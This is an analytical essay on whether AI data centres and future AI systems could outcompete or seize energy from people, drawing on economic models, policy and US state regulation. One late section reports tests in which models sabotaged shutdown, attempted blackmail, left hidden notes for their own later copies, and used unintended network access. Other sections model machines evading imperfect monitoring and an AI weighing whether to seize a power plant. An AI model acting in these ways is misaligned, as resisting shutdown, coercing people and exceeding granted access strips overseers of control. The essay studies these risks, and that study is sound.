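American data centres can compete for the gas and turbines that poorer countries also need, even though they can't buy power from an African grid. In 2022, after Russia cut its gas deliveries, European buyers outbid Pakistan and Bangladesh for shiploads of liquefied gas, and both countries had long power cuts. Data centres had little to do with this, but it is an example of richer buyers taking energy from poorer ones within months, much faster than anyone could have built new supply.

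PJM's prices are a milder version of the same thing, but PJM is short of power plants only for a small number of very hot or cold hours. In most other hours it has electricity to spare. A data centre that shut down for the worst 50 hours of the year would lose only about 0.6% of its running time. The subsistence argument, by contrast, depends on a shortage that lasts all year and that new plants can't end. The best evidence of that would be wholesale prices that stayed far above the cost of building new supply long after investors had had time to build it. PJM's prices have been high for only a few auctions, which is less time than many power plants take to plan and build.

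## AI systems that buy energy for themselves, or take it

People own the companies that now bid for electricity to run data centres. When a chip earns more than its power costs, the profit goes to shareholders, who spend some of it on food, houses and other people's work. If AI systems kept the profit and spent it on more machines, people would lose that income too. AI systems that could overpower people could take energy without paying for it.

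### Humans and machines as two populations

In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), Korinek models humans and machines as two populations that absorb resources, supply labour and multiply. Either population grows when it gets more than its upkeep requires and shrinks when it gets less. Economists usually count a meal as consumption and a new server as investment, but Korinek sees no basic difference, telling the Darden School of Business that "humans consume food and machines absorb electricity."

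A fixed resource, such as land or energy, limits how many humans and machines there can be. Korinek calls the possible long-run combinations of the two the Malthusian frontier, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until food runs short. Along the frontier, the resource can support more humans only if there are fewer machines.

This example uses Korinek's formula with invented numbers. An island produces 100 × √*N* units of output a year, where *N* is the number of workers, human and machine, all equally productive. A human needs one unit a year and a machine needs a tenth of a unit. Workers receive half of the output as wages, and landowners receive the other half as rent.

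| Who owns the land | Humans | Machines | Wage, as a share of what a human needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, before machines exist | 10,000 | 0 | 50% |
| Humans own all of it | 27,800 | 222,000 | 10% |
| Humans own half | 20,300 | 556,000 | 7% |
| Humans own a tenth | 5,000 | 902,000 | 5% |
| Machines own all of it | 0 | 1,000,000 | 5% |

As long as humans own all the land, they benefit from the machines. Wages fall to a tenth of what a human needs, but rents rise so much that the island can support nearly three times as many people. The machines earn exactly enough to cover their upkeep. Korinek remarks that one could call them human property, or free but with nothing left after upkeep, since the numbers are the same either way.

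Once machines own land, they spend their rent on more machines. Humans who keep only a tenth of the land end up half as numerous as they were before machines existed. To match their earlier numbers, they would need to keep about a fifth. These figures describe the largest populations the island could support, with everyone at subsistence, so a smaller human population with the same land would live better.

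Ownership therefore determines the point on the frontier. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek lists what could shift that point in the machines' favour. Machines might start out owning something, or save more than humans do because they are more productive or more patient. They might also outwit people or use brute force.

AI systems wouldn't necessarily need new legal rights to own land. A company can own a power plant, and an AI system that ran the company in practice would control the plant. Korinek sees large technology companies as early examples of artificial agents, because they spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves while shareholders have little say. This overstates the companies' independence, since shareholders can still sell their shares or vote out a board.

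Whether better machines help or hurt humans depends on who owns the land. Suppose each machine on the island needed a hundredth of a unit instead of a tenth. The land could then support about 250,000 humans if they owned all of it, but they would still die out if they owned none.

Korinek also states a general result that if machines keep becoming more productive, human wages and numbers head toward zero unless at least one of three conditions holds. The conditions are that AI systems own nothing, that they have no use for any of the fixed resources that human necessities require, and that they need something only human labour can provide. AGI rules out the third by definition. Machines that ran entirely on solar power in space might satisfy the second.

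His slides don't prove the result, and on the island humans die out only if their share of the land keeps shrinking. If they kept a tenth of the land, they would gain from better machines because the rent on it would rise. Their number would grow from 5,000 to about 48,000 as the machines' upkeep fell tenfold. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether people would lose or sell what they own.

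### An economy without human customers

The LessWrong critic who asked who would buy the machines' output was raising a common objection, that an economy can't run without human consumers. Korinek calls this a fallacy. In the last row of the table, a million machines produce 100,000 units a year and use all of them for their own upkeep. Mines sell metal to chip factories, chip factories sell chips to data centres, and data centres sell designs and instructions back to the mines, so every seller has a buyer even though no human buys anything.

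This proves that such an economy is possible, but it doesn't show how today's economy could turn into one. If a company built power plants only to run machines that built more power plants, its human owner would never get a dividend, and at some point she would want to take money out and spend it. AI companies now depend on human customers and investors. If both ran out of money, AI development could stall before machines were able to buy from each other on a large scale. The transition requires either AI systems that control their own earnings or human owners who are content to reinvest their profits forever.

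### From trade to falling birth rates

Korinek and Stiglitz use the same model to describe how people might lose out over time. They assume that people don't own the AI systems, or can't enforce their ownership. People could still threaten to switch off machines somewhat more intelligent than themselves. If the gap in intelligence became too large, Korinek and Stiglitz write, people would be like a two-year-old trying to assert property rights over adults.

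At first, people gain because they can buy many new things that AI systems make cheaply. There are few AI systems, and most of what they compete for, such as silicon, matters little to humans, so they have little effect on the price of necessities. Programmers and owners of intellectual property do especially well because AI systems need what they have, but people without useful skills already see their incomes decline.

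The machines then multiply as the cost of producing each one keeps falling, while raising a child takes about as much food and housing as it always has. Fierce competition for land and energy makes both too expensive for people on ordinary incomes.

Korinek and Stiglitz don't expect this to end in mass starvation, because people choose how many children to have, and many would decide they couldn't afford enough space and education for two. If couples had one child on average, the population would halve each generation without anyone needing to go hungry. It would fall from 8 billion to about 8 million in ten generations, or around 300 years.

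That makes the scenario hard to recognise from birth rates. South Korea is one of the world's richest countries and had no AI systems competing for its land, yet women there had about 0.75 children each in 2024. Expensive housing and schooling are among the usual explanations, but so are long working hours and changing views of marriage.

A shrinking population might also stop shrinking. If people kept their land and left it to their children, each generation of only children would inherit twice as much per person as the last, and people could afford larger families again. The decline would continue only if people kept losing property as well as having few children.

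People who own land might well sell it to AI systems. Korinek and Stiglitz think AI systems could be more patient than people and could earn higher returns from the same land. Suppose a family owns a field that rents for $10,000 a year. Human buyers who want a 5% return would pay $200,000 for it, while an AI system that accepts a 2% return would pay $500,000. Selling would make the family better off for a lifetime, but its descendants would have to rent land from AI systems. This is why Korinek and Stiglitz consider restricting such sales.

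They also concede that energy might never become the limit, because very capable AI systems could work on each shortage in turn. All of this assumes that AI systems respect property rights, which is plausible only while they gain from doing so or can't violate them.

### Machines that copy themselves too often

People could also lose the benefits of energy they still own. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which humans own every company and all the electricity, and can unplug any machine. In most versions of the model, human consumption still falls to zero.

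The supply of electricity is fixed. Each machine turns electricity into output, and its software determines how much of that output becomes new machines and how much becomes consumer goods. New machines run a copy of the same software. A well-behaved machine makes exactly one replacement for itself, then produces consumer goods until it wears out.

Now suppose a copying error produces a machine that makes 1.01 replacements. It supplies people with slightly less, but the number of its descendants grows by 1% a generation, while the other machines only replace themselves. After 1,000 generations there could be about 20,000 times as many of its descendants, if nothing stopped them. This could happen without anyone designing the machine to be selfish, just as a mutation can spread in biology because it helps an organism leave more offspring.

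Prices can stop machines that copy themselves too much from taking over if buyers know exactly what software each machine runs. Buyers then pay nothing for those machines, so companies have little reason to supply them with electricity, and the faulty software disappears. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, all machines sell for the same price and get the same electricity, and those that copy themselves most take over.

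The paper's surprising result concerns the cases in between, where buyers can measure how many copies a machine has made, but with some error. Suppose the error is at most 10% either way. Buyers accept a reading of 1.05 because it might come from a good machine, but a reading above 1.10 shows that the machine has made too many copies. A machine that makes 1% too many produces such a reading only when the measurement is almost 10% too high. If errors that large are rare enough, the machine gains more from its extra copies than it loses from getting caught.

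Suppose measurement errors are most likely to be near zero, and their likelihood falls linearly to zero at 10%. A machine that makes 1% too many copies is then caught 0.5% of the time. Even if people scrap all the copies of every machine they catch, its line still grows by about 0.5% a generation, whereas the line of a machine that made 5% too many would die out. Halving the excess quarters the chance of detection, so a line with a small enough excess always grows. Ely and Szentes prove that this holds for any imperfect measurement, however accurate. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only more machines.

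But the theorem doesn't cover how long the takeover takes, and accurate measurement slows it greatly. With errors of up to 10%, software that starts in one machine in a million takes at least a few thousand generations to become common if people scrap everything they catch. With errors of up to 1%, the fastest growth under the same conditions is 0.005% a generation, and the takeover takes more than 250,000 generations. People would have plenty of time to improve their tests, unless machines reproduced very quickly.

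The result also depends on large errors becoming gradually rarer. If all errors up to 10% were equally likely, people would have a 5% chance of catching the machine that made 1% too many copies, and scrapping its copies would be enough to eliminate it. Nobody in the model does anything except buy and sell. In a real economy, people would notice shops emptying and governments would intervene, though perhaps too late if the machines were widespread and hard to replace.

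In the model, the price of electricity is zero once the takeover is complete. People own all the electricity, so they aren't outbid for it, but the machines no longer use it to produce anything people want. So a low electricity price wouldn't always be reassuring, and owning the power plants protects people only if the machines those plants power still produce what people want.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich question how closely AI development resembles natural selection. They are replying to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition would favour selfish AI. They argue that people choose which AI systems to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to keep, and that customers don't want selfish AI. But they agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the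 AI researcher Luc Steels have since taken up the question in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Their paper describes "evolvable AI", which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains as systems that can themselves undergo evolution.

### Why an AI system might take energy

An AI system could seek energy as a means to some other goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued this using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he writes, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

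The game-playing robot plays better with more computing power, which takes energy, so more energy helps it win. It also has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro names space, time, free energy and matter as resources that help with almost any goal. The robot doesn't dislike people, but if its goal doesn't include their welfare, harm to them doesn't count against a plan.

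Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) lists trade, as well as theft and murder, among the ways AI systems could get resources. It also predicts that these systems will develop new sources of energy, such as solar power and fusion, and use the resources they have more efficiently. A robot that can get cheap electricity from its own solar panels gains little by stealing it from a power station.

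Omohundro shows that an AI system has a reason to acquire energy, but he says this only of "almost" all goals, and other reasons can outweigh it. More computing power hardly helps a robot whose only goal is to win one game against a weak opponent, and stealing it could lead the owners to shut the robot down before it finishes. The reason to acquire energy is strongest for a system that nobody can stop and whose goal can always be achieved a little more fully. How often AI systems will have such goals is an empirical question that Omohundro's argument doesn't settle.

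### The Sun and the $77

Some optimists argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have no reason to bother with the Earth, because nearly all of the Sun's energy misses it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered them in a series of Twitter posts in 2024, which MIRI republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

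Yudkowsky imagines machines that surround the Sun with solar collectors and absorb nearly all its light. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would reduce their energy by 0.0000000454%. The same fraction of the $170 billion that the businessman Bernard Arnault owned comes to $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger that amount, but that doesn't mean he will. Likewise, the machines might not leave the gap even though they could easily spare the energy.

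The stranger could try to earn the $77 by selling Arnault a biscuit, but that works only if Arnault wants the biscuit and can't get one for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky argues that people could likewise keep their sunlight by trading only if what they produce with it is worth more to the machines than what the machines could produce with it. Europeans could have gained from trading with Native Americans, but many thought they would gain more by taking their land.

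He also expects some AI system to want all the light. An AI satisfied with a small solar panel in the woods would earn its developer nothing, so the developer would build a more ambitious one. Even if most AI systems wanted little, a single one that always had a use for more energy would take what the others left.

This is a convincing answer to the optimists. The size of the Sun doesn't protect anyone from an AI that can take all its light and doesn't care about people at all. But it does matter if the AI cares slightly, because sparing the Earth would mean giving up less than a billionth of the available energy. Very weak concern for people might then be enough, as might a promise or curiosity about the species that built it. Yudkowsky replies that developers don't know how to give an AI even that much concern. If they did, he argues, they wouldn't need the Sun to be large, because human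 bodies need only a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

Arnault's example is consistent with both views. Rich people do give money away, but nobody can count on being the one who gets it.

### When force decides

If AI systems can take energy rather than buy it, it matters much less whether they use it more efficiently than people. Efficiency helps determine who can pay more in a market, but a system that takes energy doesn't have to pay for it.

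For example, an AI system could buy a power plant for $900 million. Or it could hack the plant's controls for $100 million and risk losing computers worth $10 billion if people struck back. Taking the plant costs less on average if the chance of retaliation is below 8%. That calculation doesn't depend on how much work the AI does per kilowatt-hour. A wasteful system might be more dangerous, because it would need more plants.

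Energy efficiency would still matter somewhat in a conflict. An AI that ran on less energy could operate more copies of itself on the same stolen power, and would be harder to defeat by cutting off the supply. But people already use energy very efficiently compared with many machines they have built, and that wouldn't help them against a much more capable opponent.

The same is true of several defences that work in a market. Dividends and pensions, for example, are claims on other people and have value only while somebody enforces them. An AI could also attack when electricity was cheap and there was no shortage, either to secure energy for later or to stop people from turning it off.

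### Trade as an alternative to conflict

That fear could make both sides attack even if each would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law leaves humans and AI systems with conflicting goals in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. AI systems gain little from cooperating because they can't own anything and people may legally switch them off at will. People who know this have a reason to attack first.

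Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side gets 4 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each side gets more by attacking whatever the other does (6 instead of 4, or 1 instead of 0), so both attack and get 1.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose changing the numbers by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, which companies already have even though they aren't human either. If peaceful trade added 5 for each side, keeping the peace would be worth 9, and attacking a peaceful partner would still bring only 6. They don't think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would be enough. An AI system with only that right would have nothing to lose by fighting except its safety, whereas one with a contract could lose future income.

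Trade doesn't remove the danger completely. In the example, attacking is still the better response to an opponent who attacks, so peace depends on each side believing that the other won't attack. It also depends on the gains from trade staying large. If trade adds only 1, peace is worth 5 and attacking, at 6, is again the better choice. The gains could shrink like this as AI improves, because once machines can do all human work more cheaply, people may have little to sell them that is worth more than the land and energy people use.

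Salib and Goldstein's proposal also conflicts with one of Korinek's conditions for human survival, that AI systems own nothing. They want AI systems to own property so that the systems won't steal it. This could reduce the risk of theft but make it easier for AI systems to buy people out. The two ideas are compatible if AI systems may own some things but not the land and energy people need to live, although this bargain would appeal less to a system that wants land and energy most.

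### Do current AI systems seek resources?

All these scenarios require AI systems that have goals of their own, or at least act as if they did. *The Selfish Machine* describes the view of the researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who doubt that AI will want to dominate anyone, since people got that desire from evolution and AI didn't evolve. This is a good reply to the idea that intelligent beings are naturally greedy, but it doesn't apply to Omohundro's chess robot, which takes resources only because they help it win.

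In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) review experiments on whether language models have consistent preferences. In some, the models choose much as an economist's rational consumer would. Other researchers dispute that the models' preferences are stable, and Hadfield and Koh think there is too little evidence to decide. A system whose aims changed with the wording of a request would be unlikely to spend decades buying up farmland, though it could still do damage during a single task.

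In tests, AI models have behaved in ways that resemble parts of Omohundro's list. Hadfield and Koh report that o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a mechanism that would have shut it down. Claude, Anthropic's model, tried to blackmail people who it believed were about to shut it down. In another test, it expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself.

Yudkowsky's example is a computer-security test of o1, an earlier OpenAI model. o1 had to break into a program and read a secret text, but the program had failed to start. o1 searched the network, found a badly secured control system and used it to start a new copy of the program with an added command that printed the text. OpenAI reported that the model hadn't escaped the test environment. o1 gained access that nobody had meant to give it, but used that access only to finish its assigned task.

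None of these examples involves a system trying to get more electricity. They are also weak evidence about long-term goals, because testers often design such situations to provoke bad behaviour, and a model may protect itself in one scenario without having survival as a lasting goal. But they do show that a system can work around obstacles, including human instructions, in ways its developers didn't intend.

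An AI system trying to get energy for itself would probably look for computers first, because electricity is of little use to it without chips, and chips in data centres already have power that somebody else pays for. Criminals have for years infected other people's computers with programs that mine cryptocurrency using electricity the owners pay for. An AI agent could do the same with a stolen password long before any AI could seize a power station.

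## Ownership, transfers and rules that could secure energy for people

The argument's last premise is that people have no other income or right that secures them a share of the energy. Governments can affect this premise more directly than the others, because they decide what to tax, whom to support and whose electricity is cut first in a shortage.

### Income without wages

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict in *Life after work* that full automation will cut wages, possibly to below subsistence, but that most people will end up rich because income from investments, property and the state will rise by much more. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have a commercial interest in full automation being good news.

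Barnett and colleagues cite child labour as one precedent. Farm families once needed their children's work, and stopped relying on it when machines made the adults productive enough to support everyone. They think people could come to see all human labour that way. They also point out that as developed countries grew richer, they spent more on people who don't work. Social spending, which includes pensions, disability support and health care, rose from less than 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35% in the 21st.

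They also compare the future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on pensions of at least $5,700 a month. After full automation, machines could do the migrants' work and all of humanity could live like Qatari citizens. But Qataris live well because their state owns a huge amount of natural gas and shares some of the proceeds with them. The migrants do nearly all the work but don't qualify for most welfare benefits. In such an economy, what people receive depends on their citizenship, and most people aren't citizens of a country that leads in AI.

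Barnett and colleagues suggest that a tenfold rise in US GDP, which they call very conservative, could fund Social Security payments of over $150,000 a year to everyone aged 18 or over. That would cost about $40 trillion a year, or 13% of an economy ten times as large as today's, so the country could afford it. But the payroll taxes that fund Social Security now raise only about $1.3 trillion a year, and ten times as much would cover only a third of the cost. Because these are taxes on wages, they would raise very little once wages had collapsed, and the government would have to tax capital or land instead.

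### Who owns the capital

Barnett and colleagues expect even a small amount of capital to be enough for a comfortable life, because its owner would share in the growth. In the United States, the poorer half of households own about 2.5% of household wealth, or roughly $60,000 each on average, though some have more debt than assets. At a 5% return, $60,000 would bring in $3,000 a year, or $30,000 if the holdings rose tenfold in value. Much of this wealth is in homes, which save their owners rent but don't provide money for food.

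The same calculation is much less reassuring worldwide. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorer half of adults own 2% of all wealth, or about $4,100 each after adjusting for local prices. A 5% return on that is $205 a year. If their wealth grew tenfold, the same return would average $5.60 a day, but many of them own far less than the average. Poor families also hold much of their wealth in livestock, tools, motorbikes and similar goods, which wouldn't become ten times as valuable because of growth in computing.

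The kind of property people own matters too. If the gains from automation go to the owners of fixed factors such as land, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, machines that anyone can copy would earn little beyond their cost. A pension fund invested in robot makers could do badly while farmland prices rose sharply. A Kenyan family with two acres might be better off than a Londoner with some savings and a rented flat, if the family kept its land.

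Barnett and colleagues concede that people with very little capital might "perhaps even starve". They consider this risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies, because those countries already redistribute so much income. They don't say the same for people elsewhere, and more than 80% of people live outside high-income countries. According to the International Labour Organization, only about one person in ten in low-income countries receives any social-protection benefit.

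### What it would cost to feed and power everyone

A much larger economy could easily afford to keep everyone alive. If food costs $5 per person per day, and everyone uses today's world average of 2,500 watts of primary energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, each person would need about $1,800 a year for food and $1,100 for energy. For 8 billion people, that is $23 trillion a year, about a fifth of the world's present output of roughly $115 trillion. This total counts some energy twice, because part of it goes into producing the food.

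The table shows what share of a larger economy the same amount of food and energy would take up at different prices relative to everything else.

| Size of the world economy | Prices stay the same | Prices rise tenfold | Prices rise as fast as output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 times today's | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| 500 times today's | 0.04% | 0.4% | 20% |

In Barnett's wage formula, land rent rises in proportion to output, which is close to the case in the last column. In that case, growth does not make food and energy easier to afford. Even so, 20% of output is within the range that rich countries already devote to social spending.

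Energy prices could rise even faster than output if energy were hard to replace. But the sellers of energy can't earn more than the economy's entire income, which limits how high prices can go. If people and machines shared Shulman's 10¹⁶ watts, people's present use would be 0.2% of the supply, so it couldn't cost more than 0.2% of all income. The limit is much weaker for land, because farms and pastures cover about a third of it.

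These totals assume that money crosses borders. At today's prices, feeding and powering the poorer half of humanity would take about 1% of an economy ten times as large as today's. In 2024, the main donor countries gave about a third of 1% of their national income in aid, and several have cut their aid budgets since. So to support people in countries that own no AI, donors would have to give a larger share of their income as well as become richer.

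### Taxing land or forbidding its sale

A tax on land is an unusually good way to pay for such support because it doesn't reduce the amount of land, whereas heavy taxes on factories lead companies to build fewer of them. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that if a fixed factor such as land collects the gains from automation, governments can tax those gains and share them out without discouraging production. In the example where labour and capital grow 1,000-fold, output rises about 500-fold and the fixed factor earns 10% of it, so taxing half of that income would raise about 25 times the world's present output.

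Such a tax has to separate the value of the land from the value of what people have built on it. Taxing solar panels would discourage people from making them, but taxing the desert beneath them wouldn't. Landowners would also oppose the tax. But it could help some poor, sunny countries, such as Niger, if they kept control of their deserts and machines had a use for them.

Korinek and Stiglitz also propose banning people from transferring their land to AI systems. Humans collectively own all the land at the start, so those who kept theirs could go on using it however expensive it became. Korinek and Stiglitz call the result a kind of human "reservation" in an economy that AI dominates.

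They think people would be tempted to sell because patient AI systems could outbid human buyers. Take the earlier example of the field that earns $10,000 a year. If an AI system could earn twice as much from it and accepted a 2% return, it could offer $1 million, five times what a human buyer would pay. A family whose wages had just collapsed would find that hard to refuse. Each sale also barely changes how much land humans hold in total, so people have little reason to turn down an offer for humanity's sake.

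Native Americans lost almost two-thirds of their land in less than 50 years, going from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided much tribal land into individual plots, which the owners could generally sell after 25 years. Many poor families sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. But the government also declared much of the land surplus and opened it to settlers, which a ban on private sales wouldn't have stopped.

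A ban has drawbacks for the people it protects. Somebody who can't sell land usually can't borrow against it, which makes it harder to start a business or move to a city. Owners might get around the ban with 99-year leases, or by selling to companies that humans own on paper but AI systems run. The ban also does nothing for people who own no land, unless a government gives them some first.

Energy needs a different rule because people use it up. Korinek and Stiglitz would give people permanent rights to use energy, or an income that the government regularly adjusts to its price. For example, a person might have a right to 12 kilowatt-hours a day, the earlier estimate of the electricity needed to grow one person's food. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $1.20 a day. If the price rose to $5, a fixed payment of $1.20 would buy only about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, and an adjusted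 payment would have to rise to $60 a day. Paying that to 8 billion people would cost about $175 trillion a year, more than the world's current annual output, so governments could afford it only if the economy had also grown.

A right to the electricity itself would avoid having to adjust payments, but a person who can sell that right might sell it in a bad year and regret it for the rest of her life. If she can sell neither the right nor the electricity, she can't exchange spare electricity for medicine. The law could let her sell each day's electricity but not the right to receive it.

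### Limiting what data centres can use

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith favours limits on data centres, which would restrict the bidders for energy. The limits would protect even people who own nothing, without requiring them to manage land or claim a payment.

However, a limit on energy wouldn't limit computing power for long. If the energy efficiency of chips keeps rising by 40% a year, data centres with a fixed amount of electricity could do 29 times as much computing after ten years. People would still have energy. But Smith also expects scarce compute to protect their wages, and that protection would weaken every year. To preserve it, governments would have to limit the number of chips or keep lowering the energy limit.

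A country that limits data centres also gives up income. At March 2026 rental prices, a gigawatt of H100 chips could bring in about $14.7 billion a year, and a neighbouring country might host the data centres to get that income. If companies moved them there, people in the first country would keep their electricity but could still face higher world prices for gas and food.

Smith mentions taxing AI's owners as an alternative. A tax of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise almost $900 million a year from a gigawatt of data centres. The tax might not free up much electricity, since owners could afford to pay about 80 cents per kilowatt-hour. A government that wanted both the money and the energy could limit data centres' electricity use and auction permits within that limit.

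### Rules that already allocate electricity

Most households already get electricity under rules that don't reserve it for the highest bidder. In much of the United States, one utility delivers power in each area and must serve every customer who pays the approved rates. State regulators set household rates to cover the utility's costs plus a reasonable profit. A family therefore doesn't have to outbid a data centre for each kilowatt-hour, even when the data centre would pay several times as much.

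These rules protect people better against being outbid than against being unable to pay. A household that can't pay its bill can lose its supply, although many states forbid disconnections in very cold or hot weather. Households also pay for new power plants and lines through their rates, as they have in the PJM region. The duty to serve generally covers data centres too, so a utility may have to build for them even if its other customers don't benefit. In most of Texas, households buy electricity from competing retailers, and regulators don't set the price of the energy itself.

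Separate tariffs for large users are meant to keep the cost of supplying them off other people's bills. Since 2025, a utility in Ohio has required new data centres above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85% of the power they ask for, even if they use less. A data centre that reserved 100 megawatts and used 40 would pay for 85. This discourages exaggerated requests and leaves households with less of the cost if a project fails.

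Texas may adopt something similar. The state's utility regulators are considering a standard contract that would make large users pay the full cost of their connection equipment and a minimum bill based on the peak demand they signed up for, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Comments are due by 14 December 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has told regulators to draw up plans to make data centres pay more for energy or supply their own, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026).

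Congress considered a weaker measure, the Ratepayer Protection Act. Critics called it largely symbolic because it would have required state regulators to consider cost-sharing rules but not to adopt them, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), from the partisan outlet American Journal News. Senate Democrats blocked the bill, according to *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion piece by campaigners published by Common Dreams.

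### Who loses power first

In a severe shortage, grid operators cut some customers off to keep the whole grid from failing. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, millions of homes lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The wholesale price reached its cap of $9 per kilowatt-hour, but households in a neighbourhood that the utility had switched off couldn't get power by paying more.

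A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires large new electricity users such as data centres to accept being cut off in an emergency, according to Kern (2026) in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*. They must also prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and disclose duplicate applications elsewhere in the state. If electricity were auctioned in an emergency instead, families would be at greater risk of losing power than data centres, because a data centre can bid more for electricity than most families can pay for heating.

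This protection applies only during the few hours when the grid is about to fail. To protect people in a year-round shortage, a law would have to reserve part of the supply permanently. Data centres with their own gas generators can also keep running while the grid is short of power.

### The Texas pause and the proposed moratoria

On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre trying to connect to the state's main grid. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and that about 90% of the requests came from data centres. The grid operator, ERCOT, paused its first joint study of large projects and stopped approving new power connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more.

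Many of those projects will never be built. In September, ERCOT excluded 373 of them, with a combined demand of 302 gigawatts, from the first study. It provisionally put 204 projects in its top tier, and those alone would need 66 gigawatts, more than two-thirds of the record demand.

In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency resumed issuing them in mid-November, and some journalists took this to mean that the whole freeze had ended. But according to National Law Review, there was no known public sign as of 28 November that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss them a week later.

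The pause may not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or sites that generate all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A stricter pause could also replace it. Abbott lost re-election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. She has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write tougher rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

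New York went further in July, when Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium on large data centres, suspending state environmental permits for projects above 50 megawatts for up to a year. She has until the end of 2026 to decide on a separate bill from the legislature that would lower the threshold to 20 megawatts, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). New York loses less from the order than Texas would, because the largest data centres haven't tended to go to New York. AP's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reports that Maine's governor vetoed a similar measure because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had lost its mill.

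Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt the construction and upgrading of data centres nationwide if they develop or run AI at scale. It would also cover other sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense racks or liquid cooling AI chips typically need. Building could resume only after Congress had passed laws ensuring, among other things, that new data centres don't raise consumers' electricity bills, that local people can reject them, and that AI companies' wealth is shared with the American people. The act would also bar American companies from exporting chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws.

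The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* still listed it in committee in August. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that some House members called for the bill to be passed at a press conference on 17 November. But unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. President Trump, who supports building more data centres, could also veto it.

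A moratorium would slow the growth of demand but wouldn't give anyone a right to electricity. Existing data centres could still bid for power, and people who lost their wages would still need an income to pay for it. The sharing that Sanders's bill requires would help provide that income, but only for Americans.

### Would states still protect people they don't need?

Nearly all these protections depend on governments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states look after their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, do the work and serve as soldiers and police. A state that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI did the work and generated most of the tax revenue, those reasons would weaken.

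Citizens would also find it harder to resist. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and may stage a coup if the government treats them too badly, but automated police and weapons might never refuse orders. Better surveillance could also let a government stop protests before they start. Elections might continue, but Kulveit and colleagues think they could matter less as politicians come to rely on AI systems to write and interpret laws.

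Proposals to replace wages with public payments face a serious problem, because they would make citizens depend on the government for income. Today a government needs its citizens' taxes, which gives them some power over it. If it instead paid everyone an income out of AI profits, it would gain power over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because solving the economic problem through the state makes people more dependent on it while its reasons to serve them are weakening.

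Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar argument about the rich. He thinks business owners and politicians have supported public education and other reforms partly because they depended on other people's labour. Once they no longer needed that labour, they would have no incentive to support a basic income. They might even see no reason for most people to exist if machines could provide the same services with less energy. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

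Smith and Barnett and colleagues both offer reasons to doubt *Gradual Disempowerment*, although Smith first published his essay before it appeared and Barnett and colleagues don't mention it. Smith trusts most governments to step in, because societies "seem not to allow" a few owners to take everything. That is more a hope than an argument, and British officials let grain leave India during a famine. But Indians had no vote to remove their rulers with, as people in democracies still would, at least at first.

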